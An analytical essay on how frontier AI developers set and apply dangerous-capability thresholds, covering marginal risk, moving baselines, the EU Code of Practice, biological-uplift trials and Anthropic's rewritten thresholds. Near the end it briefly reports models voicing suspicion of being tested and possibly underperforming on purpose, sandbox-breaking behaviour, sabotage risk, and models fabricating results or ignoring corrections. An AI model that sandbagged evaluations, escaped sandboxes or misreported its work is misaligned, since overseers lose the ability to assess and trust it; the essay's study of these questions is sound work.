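Williams and colleagues describe two ways safety standards could erode even if companies judged marginal risk perfectly. In the first, one careless company weakens its safeguards and the others quickly follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage. In the second, many companies each accept a small increase in risk, and nobody notices the total. They suggest both are more likely if no regulator steps in or watches the overall level of risk.

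A company's marginal contribution to risk can look small even when the total risk is enormous. A commenter on the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* gave a numerical example. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone, and whichever gets there first has only a 10% chance of making it safe. The chance of disaster is about 89%. With two developers it would still be about 86%, so each of the three can truthfully say that it adds less than three percentage points. The probabilities are invented, and the commenter conceded that the calculation ignores the chance of coordination, but it shows that marginal contributions can add up to far less than the total risk.

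Courts have faced this problem too. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused his disease. Each mine's operator can argue that its own precautions would not have saved him, because exposure at the other four would still have made him ill. Some legal systems hold all five operators liable anyway.

### The case for marginal risk

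Companies have good reason to use marginal risk. Nobody has a reliable figure for the total risk of a catastrophe that has never happened, but a test can show whether people get further with a new model than with an old one. *MARIA* (2025), a framework for deciding whether an AI system should replace an existing process, similarly argues that in ordinary business uses an organisation can compare the two even when the true outcomes are unknown or would take years to appear.

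Focusing on marginal risk also directs effort to where it can do some good. If a weapons program can already download a model that makes success 4.8 times as likely, a company that withholds an equivalent model prevents little harm and denies it to researchers and doctors who would have used it well. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that safety frameworks are especially valuable where a model heightens marginal risk, rather than being "merely a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

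This argument is strongest for models with public weights, because nobody can withdraw them. It is weaker when the alternative is a competitor's hosted model, which the competitor could later withdraw or protect better. Koessler and colleagues see a further problem if companies also count the models they expect competitors to release. Each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The same reasoning at several companies would have produced the risk that each treats as "existing".

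Comparing a new system with an older one also establishes safety only if the older one was safe. *MARIA* describes comparisons with processes that organisations have long treated as safe. An AI model released four months ago, itself approved by comparison with an earlier one, has no such record.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that shifting baselines may let absolute risk rise undetected across the industry. It adds that the lack of a shared baseline, together with comparisons between competitors, could make this worse and create a false sense of safety. The paper does not claim to have measured such a rise, and detecting one would require estimates of total risk, which developers currently lack.

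Ziosi and colleagues compare the AI companies' approach with a principle in European transport regulation, under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The transport rule also has a moving baseline, but it allows no increase, so risk is no higher after a hundred approvals in a row than it was at the start. The limit of 1.5 in the release example allows an increase of almost half each time. A moving baseline is therefore fairly safe if no increase is allowed and the measurements are good. AI developers could hardly accept such a rule for capabilities, which new models are meant to improve, but they could apply it to the risk that remains after safeguards.

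Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. They don't ask developers to stop using marginal risk. A developer could report marginal risk for each release to show whether withholding the model would prevent much harm, along with a second figure that counts toward a running total.

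### When does a new model need a fresh assessment?

Full assessments are slow and expensive, so developers also need a rule for deciding which models get one. Anthropic used two triggers in its policies of October 2024 and May 2025. A model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one, which meant either of the following:

- It performed at least as much better on automated tests, in areas relevant to the risks, as if Anthropic had trained the earlier model with four times the computing power. Anthropic calls this measure *effective compute*. It counts improved algorithms as well as extra hardware.
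- Six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had built up. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no good measure of how much such improvements added.

Below both limits, no further testing was necessary, although the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could order an assessment anyway.

Anthropic had to assess a model once it reached four times the effective compute of the last model assessed. Suppose each release has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. No release would reach four times its predecessor, but the first three would reach 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4 times the last assessed model, and the fourth would reach 5.1 times and require an assessment. Later releases would then be compared with the fourth model, but this does not bring back the problem of the moving baseline, because the assessment required Anthropic to judge the model against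 the capability threshold itself. If Anthropic could not show that the model was sufficiently far below that threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

The rule still allowed some growth between assessments. Suppose a company releases a model every two months, each with 1.3 times the uplift of the last, and effective compute stays below four times the last assessed model's. It can release two models before the six-month trigger applies, and the second has 1.69 times the uplift of the last assessed model. Anthropic tried to allow for this by forecasting how far test results would improve before the next assessment. If a model was just below a threshold, the officer could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

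Effective compute can fail as a warning sign for weapons capabilities. Anthropic planned to track it during early training on a weighted mix of datasets, such as coding and science. A model could improve sharply at one kind of laboratory planning without moving that average much if the skill carried little weight. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy containing this plan with one built around periodic risk reports.

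### Can developers chain small steps under the EU Code?

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess each of the most capable models before putting it on the market, though they need not repeat earlier work that is still appropriate. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at points they choose and justify, for example after a set period or amount of training. The Code sets no figure like Anthropic's fourfold increase, but with some exceptions, signatories must update their safety reports on their most capable models at least every six months, which also requires a new full assessment.

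The Code relaxes the requirements for a "similarly safe or safer model", which must meet three conditions when compared with a safe reference model. First, the developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. Second, the new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, although the developer may disregard minor capability increases that do not materially increase the risk. Third, the developer must know of no other difference, such as new tools or weaker safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially.

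The developer of a qualifying model can skip independent external evaluation before release and need not give outside evaluators free access to the model afterwards. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer may not have to publish summaries either. The provision makes sense for a family of models released together. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk by Siméon Campos, gives the example of a company training Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models at once. If the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it can rely on the Opus result for Sonnet.

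Comparing a model with a less capable one is riskier. Suppose model A has had a full assessment, and model B, which is 5% more capable, qualifies by comparison with A. If model C can then qualify by comparison with B, and so on in 5% steps, the tenth model after A will be 1.63 times as capable as A, though no comparison will have shown a difference of more than 5%.

The Code probably rules this out, though not explicitly. A reference model must either have gone on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 or have completed the full assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models. The strongest evidence that B has not completed the assessment is the rule that applies when A loses its status as a reference, which gives the developer six months to find another reference for B or complete the "exempted and/or reduced parts"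 of the full assessment. If B still has parts to complete, it has not completed the full assessment, so the developer has to compare C with A, and after ten steps the gap from A would be far too large to call minor.

A developer could argue that the exemptions are part of the process, so a model that properly qualifies for them has completed it. This reading is hard to square with the Code's instruction to interpret its terms in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. But a sentence barring exempted models from serving as references would settle the question.

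The alternative route for older models is weak in a different way, because a model released before July 2025 can be a reference without having had a full assessment, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risk unacceptable. This route can't allow endless creep, since no new models can be added to the group and the best models of 2026 are too capable to qualify by comparison with it.

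The Code's requirements for security against theft use a moving baseline. They exempt a model if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model with public weights, so each stronger public release, from any developer, can exempt more models. Exempting a model that is weaker in every respect adds little risk, because a thief could download something better. But the Code does not say how to compare models with different strengths. A model that is weaker overall but better at design might count as inferior, even though a program that already had the public model would still gain from stealing it.

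## How can a developer argue down a component score?

Sub-threshold creep can happen even when every component score is accurate, but the scores are also open to argument. Each depends on which task represents the dimension, how hard the testers try to draw out the model's abilities, whom they compare it with, how many people take part, where the pass mark lies and how they turn experts' opinions into a verdict. The developer usually makes these choices itself, and most of them have several defensible options, some of which give lower scores than others.

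### How much one score can change

Under an "all" rule, a developer needs only one low score to keep a model below the threshold. Suppose a model multiplies the program's chance of success by 1.4 at each of the five stages, and the threshold requires at least 1.35 at every stage. The model reaches the threshold. If the reviewers then find a reason to cut one score to 1.3, the model falls below it, although the overall uplift drops only from 5.4 times to 5.0 times and the program's chance of finishing from 16.8% to 15.6%. The developer can dispute whichever of the five scores is easiest to challenge.

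Other rules make this harder for the developer. Under the "any one" rule, it would have to argue down all five scores. Under the product rule, with its limit of 2.6, it would have to argue that the model gives no help at three of the five stages, or argue every score down to about 1.2.

Developers do use "all" rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the safety testing report published with those models, gives an example. For one public biology benchmark, Anthropic set the mark at human-level performance on all four parts it used. Opus 4 matched or beat the human level on three parts but fell well short on the fourth, which asks about scientific figures, so it did not reach the mark. Anthropic had chosen the four parts as the most relevant to expert skill, and this was only one of ten biological tests. Still, a team that can read scientific figures itself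 would have little need for the model's help with them.

### The Claude 4 acquisition trial

In the same card, Anthropic describes a 2025 human trial that involved most of the choices listed above. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

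| Group | Average score | Ratio to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only (control) | 25% ± 13% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had tied a ratio of 2.8 or less to acceptable risk, and a ratio of 5 or more to significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was within the acceptable range, and every participant had made critical errors. But Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out that the model had reached the amateur threshold, so it released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a precaution. It cleared Sonnet 4. With Opus 4, the company used its discretion to be more cautious than its own cutoff required.

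### The task

Every test uses a stand-in for the real work. In the acquisition trial, the stand-in is a written plan, which omits the hands-on work, where a model may help less. Anthropic acknowledged that text-based trials are much weaker proxies for real attempts, which also depend on practical skill, access to materials and persistence, but it kept a similar pass mark to be conservative.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined eight AI companies' biological tests. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg argue that a model that does badly on such questions probably adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous because the questions leave out much of the real work. In one popular test,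 for example, the model has to find errors added to published laboratory protocols, whereas a real attacker could simply read the correct version.

This asymmetry helps a developer that wants a low verdict. It can rule the danger out if the model fails the test, or say that the test was never very informative if the model passes. Several tests in the Claude 4 card had reached this point. Experts averaged 22.1% on a set of virology questions, and Anthropic used that score as its threshold. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already passed it, and Anthropic declared the test "saturated".

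Calling a test saturated is honest if it means that the test can no longer show a model to be safe. Anthropic said this about a programming test that both Claude 4 models had passed, calling it no longer valid for ruling out a capability. Dropping the saturated test and basing the verdict on tests the model still fails would be self-serving. The next model card would list the same shorter set of tests in both cases, so readers could not tell them apart unless the developer had explained each removal and kept publishing the old results.

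### Elicitation

*Elicitation* is the effort, tools and computing budget that testers use to draw out a model's full ability. The number of attempts alone can affect a score more than the choice of model. In Anthropic's tests on a set of questions about unusual biological engineering, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and the weaker Sonnet 4 averaged 0.37. Counting only the best of thirty attempts at each question raised their scores to 0.81 and 0.74.

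Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker couldn't tell which of the thirty answers was right. That makes sense for an amateur, but Anthropic used these questions to assess help to state programs, whose trained staff could throw out many of the bad answers, so the fair figure for them is probably between 0.45 and 0.81. For a long virology task in the amateur category, Anthropic did count the best of five attempts, and Opus 4's score of 0.83 exceeded the 0.8 mark for finding the capability present. There are reasons for both scoring rules, and a developer that chose between them after seeing the results could give the same reasons.

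Testers also have to decide what to do when a model refuses to answer. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations, has the same weights as its main model at the time, GPT-6 Astra, but refuses less often. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), Rosalind answered 78.3% of the questions correctly on a test of biological-risk knowledge and refused 9.4%, while Astra answered 63.3% correctly and refused 29.2%. Both raw scores are below 80%, OpenAI's indicative mark for its High level.

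OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, which was 85.0% for Rosalind. With this adjustment, the model exceeded the High marks on three of four tests, and OpenAI kept it at High. The adjusted score may be too high, since the model would probably have got some of the refused questions wrong. A company that wanted a lower classification could have accurately reported 78.3%, the share of questions the model answered correctly.

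On the same day, Infobae reports, OpenAI corrected an outside evaluator's result for GPT-6 Astra from 61.6% to 59.2%. The original test had allowed web search, while the comparison models had worked without it. The correction made the comparison fair. Rerunning the other models with web search would have done so too, and would have been closer to what an attacker can do. The correction was small and OpenAI explained it, but a company could use the same explanation to justify a much larger cut.

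Testers may also use the wrong version of a model. Anthropic ran the acquisition trial with an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the one it released. It disclosed this and said it did not expect further testing to change its verdict. However, Ho and Berg found that system cards often omit which elicitation methods the testers used and whether these were sufficient, even though such details seem unlikely to help an attacker.

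### The comparison group

An uplift ratio depends as much on the control group's score as on the score of the group with the model. The control group in the acquisition trial scored 25%. If Anthropic had recruited stronger participants who scored 36% unaided, even perfect plans from the group with the model would have produced a ratio just under 2.8, assuming that 100% is the highest possible score, so no model could have exceeded the limit for acceptable risk. Recruiting weaker participants has the opposite effect, because a low control score raises the ratio.

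The threshold should determine who takes part in the trial, but the "basic technical background" in the amateur threshold covers a wide range of people. Anthropic's account of the trial names the two firms that supplied the participants but does not describe the participants' training, so a reader cannot tell how well they match the threshold.

Comparing a model directly with people raises the same issue. Anthropic asked its models 33 questions about biological weapons that Deloitte staff had written. It had earlier collected answers from novices with science degrees, people with degrees in the field, and experts with PhDs in it. The model stood in for a novice with AI help, and to reach the cutoff it had to match or beat the experts on more than 80% of the questions. Opus 4 outscored them on 17 of the 33. This cutoff is high for a threshold about amateurs, since an amateur could become much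 more dangerous without overtaking a specialist. But the model may beat the people with ordinary degrees on nearly every question, so a cutoff set at their level might flag models that give nobody useful help.

### The number of participants

Suppose 25% of people can complete a task unaided and 50% can complete it with a model. Testers who don't know these rates give the task to ten people without the model and ten with it, and look for a difference that is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

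The true difference is 0.25. Its standard error, which measures how far the observed difference typically strays from the true one, is:

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 10 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 10) ≈ 0.21

To be significant, the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.41. By the normal approximation, this will happen about 22% of the time. With Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, the chance is only about 9%. So the developer can test a model that doubles success and usually report, truthfully, "no significant difference". The developer would need about 55 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

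An honest report would state how large an effect the trial could have detected, as Hong and colleagues did for their laboratory trial, rather than make the self-serving claim that a lack of significance is evidence of safety. Readers can't infer the developer's motive from a small trial, because participants and expert graders are expensive and a company with good intentions may also be in a hurry.

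The acquisition trial measured scores rather than success or failure, which gives more information per person, but one participant's score could still have changed the result. If one of ten people in the control group had scored 25 points lower, the control average would have fallen to 22.5%, and Opus 4's ratio would have risen from 2.53 to the limit of 2.8. Anthropic doesn't explain whether "± 13%" describes the spread between participants or the uncertainty in the average. If it is the spread, and each group had nine people, a rough 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.8 to 3.6. If it is the uncertainty, the interval is wider. Either way, the interval includes 2.8, so a firm rule-out would have been hard to defend even though the central estimate was under the limit.

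### The pass mark

A developer can also raise the mark instead of lowering a score. In the example with five scores of 1.4, raising the mark from 1.35 to 1.45 clears the model.

Ho and Berg could not work out where the marks in the acquisition trial came from. The upper mark was five times the control group's score of 25%, or 125%, which is impossible if the scale stops at 100%. Anthropic published neither the scale's range nor the rubric. It also offered an alternative upper mark, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If this means a gain of 80 percentage points, it would require a score of 105%. If it means that the group with the model must score 80%, the mark is reachable, at 3.2 times the control score. This ambiguity did not affect the verdict on Opus 4, which depended on the lower mark. But if a group using a later model had scored 95%, outsiders would not have known whether it had reached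 the upper mark.

Some of this secrecy is justified. Anthropic withholds certain marks and results because they are sensitive, and shares its full assessment with its outside testing partners. Ho and Berg accept that a rubric for weapons plans could itself be dangerous, but they doubt that this explains every omission.

Anthropic had no clear pass mark for the questions on unusual biological engineering, and planned to treat a score similar to Claude Sonnet 3.7's as weak evidence that a model was not dangerous. This applies a moving baseline to a single dimension. Anthropic itself warned of a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the crossing of an important threshold, so it did not count the result as a strong rule-out.

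Outsiders can judge a pass mark more easily when the developer has said how much risk it will accept, because they can then ask whether the mark keeps risk below that level. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that leaving companies this discretion may be pragmatic while the science is so uncertain.

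### From experts' opinions to a verdict

For work that no test covers well, developers ask specialists to question the model at length and judge how much it would help. Anthropic set no fixed threshold for these assessments. Deloitte's biosecurity staff spent three days with the Claude 4 models and noted substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in parts of the acquisition process, but also critical errors that would have stopped many actors. A reviewer could truthfully summarise this by citing either the increased risk or the critical errors alone.

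To assess whether Opus 4 could help state programs, Anthropic relied on one expert, who spent two days with the model. The expert found some uplift in at least one area but judged Opus 4 about as capable as a version of Sonnet 3.7 without safeguards, and unlikely to help specialists to a seriously worrying degree. With only one opinion, we can't tell whether, or how much, other experts would disagree.

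A developer that consults several experts must also choose how to combine their estimates. Suppose five experts estimate a model's uplift at one stage as 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.0. The median is 1.3 and the average is 1.44, so if the threshold is 1.35, the model passes under the median and fails under the average. Either method is defensible, because the median limits the effect of one outlying estimate, while the average gives weight to an expert who may have noticed something the others missed. The developer can avoid suspicion by choosing the method before it collects the estimates. It can also influence the result by inviting experts whose views it already knows, which would be almost impossible to detect from a published summary.

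### System cards from 2026

Developers have since changed many of their tests. In a later card, Anthropic replaced the acquisition trial with a virology trial aimed at its higher threshold. The change fits Anthropic's shift in focus from amateurs to state programs, but a ratio from the new trial cannot be compared with the earlier 1.70 or 2.53.

*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 System Card (2026)* divides the company's biological tests into those used to assess the High level, those used for the Critical level, and "additional informational assessments". Moving a test into the last group would stop it from counting towards either level, whatever the model scored. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes some tests that OpenAI labels exploratory. In one, the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Another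 measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone. Both are relevant to what a state program would need, but it is reasonable not to base a verdict on a new test with 21 items. That justification would weaken if the test were still labelled exploratory after several releases.

OpenAI again placed its new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, at High for biology. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on the card, reports that the model did slightly worse than before on the tests for High and slightly better on those for Critical. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested variants with and without safeguards and likewise found mixed changes and no distinct step up (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

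Anthropic's summaries for two other 2026 models rely on comparisons of overall ability. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 concludes that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. A model can be weaker overall and still be stronger on one dimension, so such a summary cannot replace the component scores.

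A component score also depends on which version of a product the testers use. Anthropic sells the same model as Fable, with strict safeguards, and as Mythos, with fewer. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable 5.2 blocks a biology request, Opus 5 answers instead. An outsider who tests Fable through its public service will therefore be scoring Opus 5 on some of the most important questions. Both 5.2 versions were also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that they were being tested, which raises the separate concern that a model might underperform on purpose.

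### When the lower score is right

Developers have good reasons to cut some scores. Anthropic found that models could sometimes score very highly on a set of computational biology tasks by looking up the answer in the literature or recalling it from training. The tasks were supposed to measure work on new threats, for which no published answer would exist, so those results overstated the danger. The critical errors in the acquisition trial are also relevant evidence, because a plan that scores 63% but fails at a necessary step may be no more useful than one that scores 25%.

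Sceptics of AI-enabled weapons point to physical bottlenecks, chiefly hands-on laboratory skill and access to equipped facilities. Ho and Berg agree that company tests barely cover these, though they think sceptics may overrate hands-on skill. Even a laboratory trial could exaggerate uplift if the task is too simple or the organisers supply equipment that a real attacker would struggle to get. It could also understate uplift, because participants have less time and determination than a real attacker. Ho and Berg conclude that the tests they reviewed are not strong evidence that AI can enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but do make the danger plausible. They therefore consider Anthropic's precaution with Opus 4 largely justified.

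They also argue that companies have an incentive to underreport dangerous capabilities or test for them too little, because a high result brings extra safety work. They do not accuse any company of manipulating a score.

One useful check is whether a developer questions its low scores as hard as its high ones. On the 33 weapons questions, Opus 4 scored slightly below Sonnet 3.7 and well below the threshold. Anthropic warned that human grading had made the scores unreliable, though it could have presented them as reassuring.

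## What happens when the threshold itself is rewritten or decided by judgement?

Developers write thresholds before the models they describe exist, and later find that some of the wording was wrong. They can keep a definition they no longer believe in or write a new one, but a new definition may change the verdict even if every component score stays the same. Where nobody can measure what the definition requires, the verdict depends on judgement, which can shift even if the wording doesn't change.

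### Three versions of one threshold

In March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) introduced a threshold for help to expert weapons programs, called CBRN-4 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Anthropic rewrote the threshold in February 2026, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), and again that May, in version 3.3. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) kept the May wording.

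| | March 2025 | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Moderately resourced state programs with expert teams | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| What the model must do | Substantially uplift development, for example through design, faster work or lower technical barriers | Significantly help the actor to make or obtain weapons and deploy them | Substitute for scarce specialists in end-to-end design and deployment |
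| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Chemical, biological | Chemical, biological |
| Minimum harm | None stated | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Baseline | The world of 2023 | None stated in the threshold | For example, only the best AI models of 2023 |

The February rewrite made the threshold easier to meet in some respects. The help no longer had to go to a state, and "significantly help" is an easier test than the one in the appendix to the 2025 policy, where Anthropic defined substantial uplift as enabling a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. But the February text required greater harm and left out nuclear and radiological weapons. It also omitted the 2025 list of ways to help, which included "substantially accelerating existing processes". Acceleration could still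 count as significant help, but assessors could no longer cite explicit wording for it.

Anthropic also changed what would happen once a model reached the threshold. In 2025 it expected CBRN-4 to require the fourth of its AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are numbered sets of safeguards, though it had not yet defined that level. In 2026 it planned only to extend ASL-3-strength protections to more uses, and it recommended the stricter standard for the whole industry.

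The May rewrite requires a more demanding kind of help, replacing a scarce specialist rather than giving significant help in general, but a lower level of harm. The other changes mostly clarify the wording. Anthropic had already said in 2025 that its policy measured risk against a 2023 baseline, and the new "well-resourced" team may be much the same as the old "moderately resourced" one. The May threshold is arguably easier to meet than the one in the 2025 appendix, because replacing one leading specialist is easier than turning junior biologists into a world-class team.

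### Is the latest change a clarification?

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 two days after the May wording took effect. In the card, Anthropic prints the February and May texts side by side and calls the change a clarification of what it had always intended. It believes its past arguments that a model had not crossed the old threshold would also work for the new one. In the policy's change log, however, Anthropic says it "revises" the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern".

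The claim about past arguments would hold if Anthropic had only clarified the threshold, but it would also hold if Anthropic had raised it, since any model below the old threshold would also be below a higher one. To show that the two wordings are equivalent, Anthropic would also need to show that any model below the new threshold is below the old one.

The February and May wordings seem to give different results in some cases. Suppose a program already employs a world-leading specialist, and a model cuts the expected length of the program's work from fifty months to thirty-six. If the weapon could do far more damage than COVID-19, the model meets the February wording because it significantly helps an expert-backed team. But it doesn't replace anyone, so on a literal reading it doesn't meet the May wording.

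Help spread across several stages can fall into the same gap. If recruiting a leading specialist would have raised a program's chance of success from 3.1% to 20%, the model that raises it to 16.8% helps the team less than the specialist would, even though most people would call a fivefold increase significant.

A model that could stand in for a specialist in developing a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19, but no worse, would also meet the May wording but not the February one. A past finding that a model fell below the threshold would therefore not carry over if it relied on February's higher minimum for harm. The finding that mattered most for Opus 4.8 doesn't seem to have relied on that minimum. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, fell short because of limits in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and sorting good hypotheses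 from bad ones.

Some readers rejected the word "clarification". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), a commentary on the card, says the new threshold is "strictly harder" to reach and that the change weakens the policy. Mowshowitz argues that lacking a top specialist is only one of many barriers, and that a well-funded state might succeed with a group of second-tier virologists. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a model's failure to reach the new threshold does not show whether it reaches the old one. "Strictly harder" overlooks the new threshold's lower minimum for harm, but both commentaries are right that Anthropic narrowed the kind of help that counts.

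The new wording probably made no difference for Opus 4.8. Anthropic had ruled out Mythos Preview under the old wording and considered Opus 4.8 weaker overall, so if that comparison holds, Opus 4.8 falls short of the threshold under both wordings. The evidence for the comparison was fairly limited, since Anthropic ran only automated tests, with no expert questioning and no trials with human participants. On nine general life-science evaluations, Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on one, tied on another and did worse on seven. It also did better on two of the automated tests related to weapons, though Anthropic attributed one of those results mainly to a grading error.

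In the card, Anthropic judged the uplift to be limited for actors who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but was uncertain how much the model might speed up those who already have the expertise. The February text would require an assessor to decide whether that acceleration amounted to significant help, whereas the May text allows the assessor to rule the threshold out without deciding this.

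### The rule-outs for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

The 2025 policy also set a threshold, AI R&D-4, for models that could "fully automate" the job of a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic. If a model reached it, Anthropic promised ASL-3 security and a written case identifying the main risks from a model pursuing harmful goals of its own and explaining how the company had reduced those risks.

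At first, Anthropic ruled this threshold out by showing that a model had not reached a lower checkpoint. The checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A model that can't do those tasks clearly can't replace a researcher. But once models can do them, assessors have to consider the threshold itself, and no set of tests covers a whole job. A junior researcher also has to decide what to try next and notice when a result looks wrong. The word "fully" makes the threshold work like an "all" rule, so an assessor can rule it out by finding one part of the job that the model does badly.

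In February 2026, Anthropic conceded that its rule-outs had become "more subjective than we would like", referring to the system cards for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic's own researchers are best placed to say whether a model can do a researcher's job, but they have a stake in the answer. Their idea of what a junior researcher does may also change as they hand more of the work to models.

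Anthropic supplemented these judgements with reports on the risk of sabotage by the model itself. When it launched Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it promised one for each later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. The report made the verdict on AI R&D-4 matter less, because readers got an analysis of misalignment risk even though Anthropic said the model had not reached the threshold.

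The promise left room for judgement. Anthropic first quoted it in the Opus 4.6 card as covering "all future models" that exceeded Opus 4.5, then publicly corrected this to "all future frontier models", to match the original. The word "frontier" means that a more capable model could fall outside the promise if Anthropic did not count it as a frontier model.

Two weeks after publishing the report, Anthropic replaced AI R&D-4 in its policy with two other thresholds. One covers models that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and it calls for an account of sabotage risk. This threshold is probably easier to reach than AI R&D-4 because it requires only a moderate ability to act autonomously. Anthropic says it applies to Opus 4.8 and some earlier models.

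The other threshold, for automated research, is much harder to reach. In Anthropic's February version, a model had to be able to fit two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. This resembles AI R&D-5, the higher of the two research thresholds in the 2025 policy. Anthropic estimated then that effective computing power grew about 35-fold in an average year, so two years' progress in one would mean roughly a thousandfold increase (35² = 1,225).

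Anthropic reworded this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The February text could have meant doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic said it meant the pace of progress. It described the April edits as mostly clarifications, but acknowledged in the change log that they included "some substantive changes" to this threshold. By July, it said the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

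The verdicts still depend on judgement. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic ruled the threshold out partly because the model was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. A model that could replace every junior researcher would still fall below the threshold on that test if the company needed its senior ones. The Opus 4.8 card gives more evidence, with five examples of the model falling short of human researchers by making things up, ignoring corrections or skipping easy checks. Mowshowitz replies that these are mostly failures of conduct, and that a later model or a better setup might avoid them. The examples also can't show how often such failures happen, because Anthropic chose them.

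### Why Anthropic gave up fixed if-then commitments

Before version 3.0, Anthropic's policy consisted mainly of if-then commitments. If a model reached a threshold, Anthropic would put stronger safeguards in place, and it would not train or deploy the model without them. Anthropic says these commitments worked in some ways, because they pushed the company to build better filters and encouraged competitors to adopt similar policies.

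Anthropic found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. Anthropic added safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking governments and other companies to act.

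Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and it doubted that one company could provide the safeguards the highest levels would require. It cited RAND's judgement that the top level of security, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose. It also argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

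The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic publishes safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and reports on risk every three to six months. It still promises to delay models in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But these promises cover only models that reach the automated-research threshold, so a model that crossed only CB-2 would not trigger them. In April, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in other cases.

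Critics reply that a commitment means little if the company can withdraw it when it becomes burdensome. In their view, the old policy never really set out when Anthropic would pause, because a pause depended on whether its leaders still thought it was a good idea. Some say employees had told them the policy was binding and that people made career decisions on that basis. Critics also point out that the company's leaders stand to gain financially from carrying on.

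Defenders answer that a new kind of policy was always likely to change a lot, and that its main purpose was to lead to regulation. The old policy also had an exception for cases where a competitor was less careful. But Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and others race ahead, "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitments without claiming that the exception applied.

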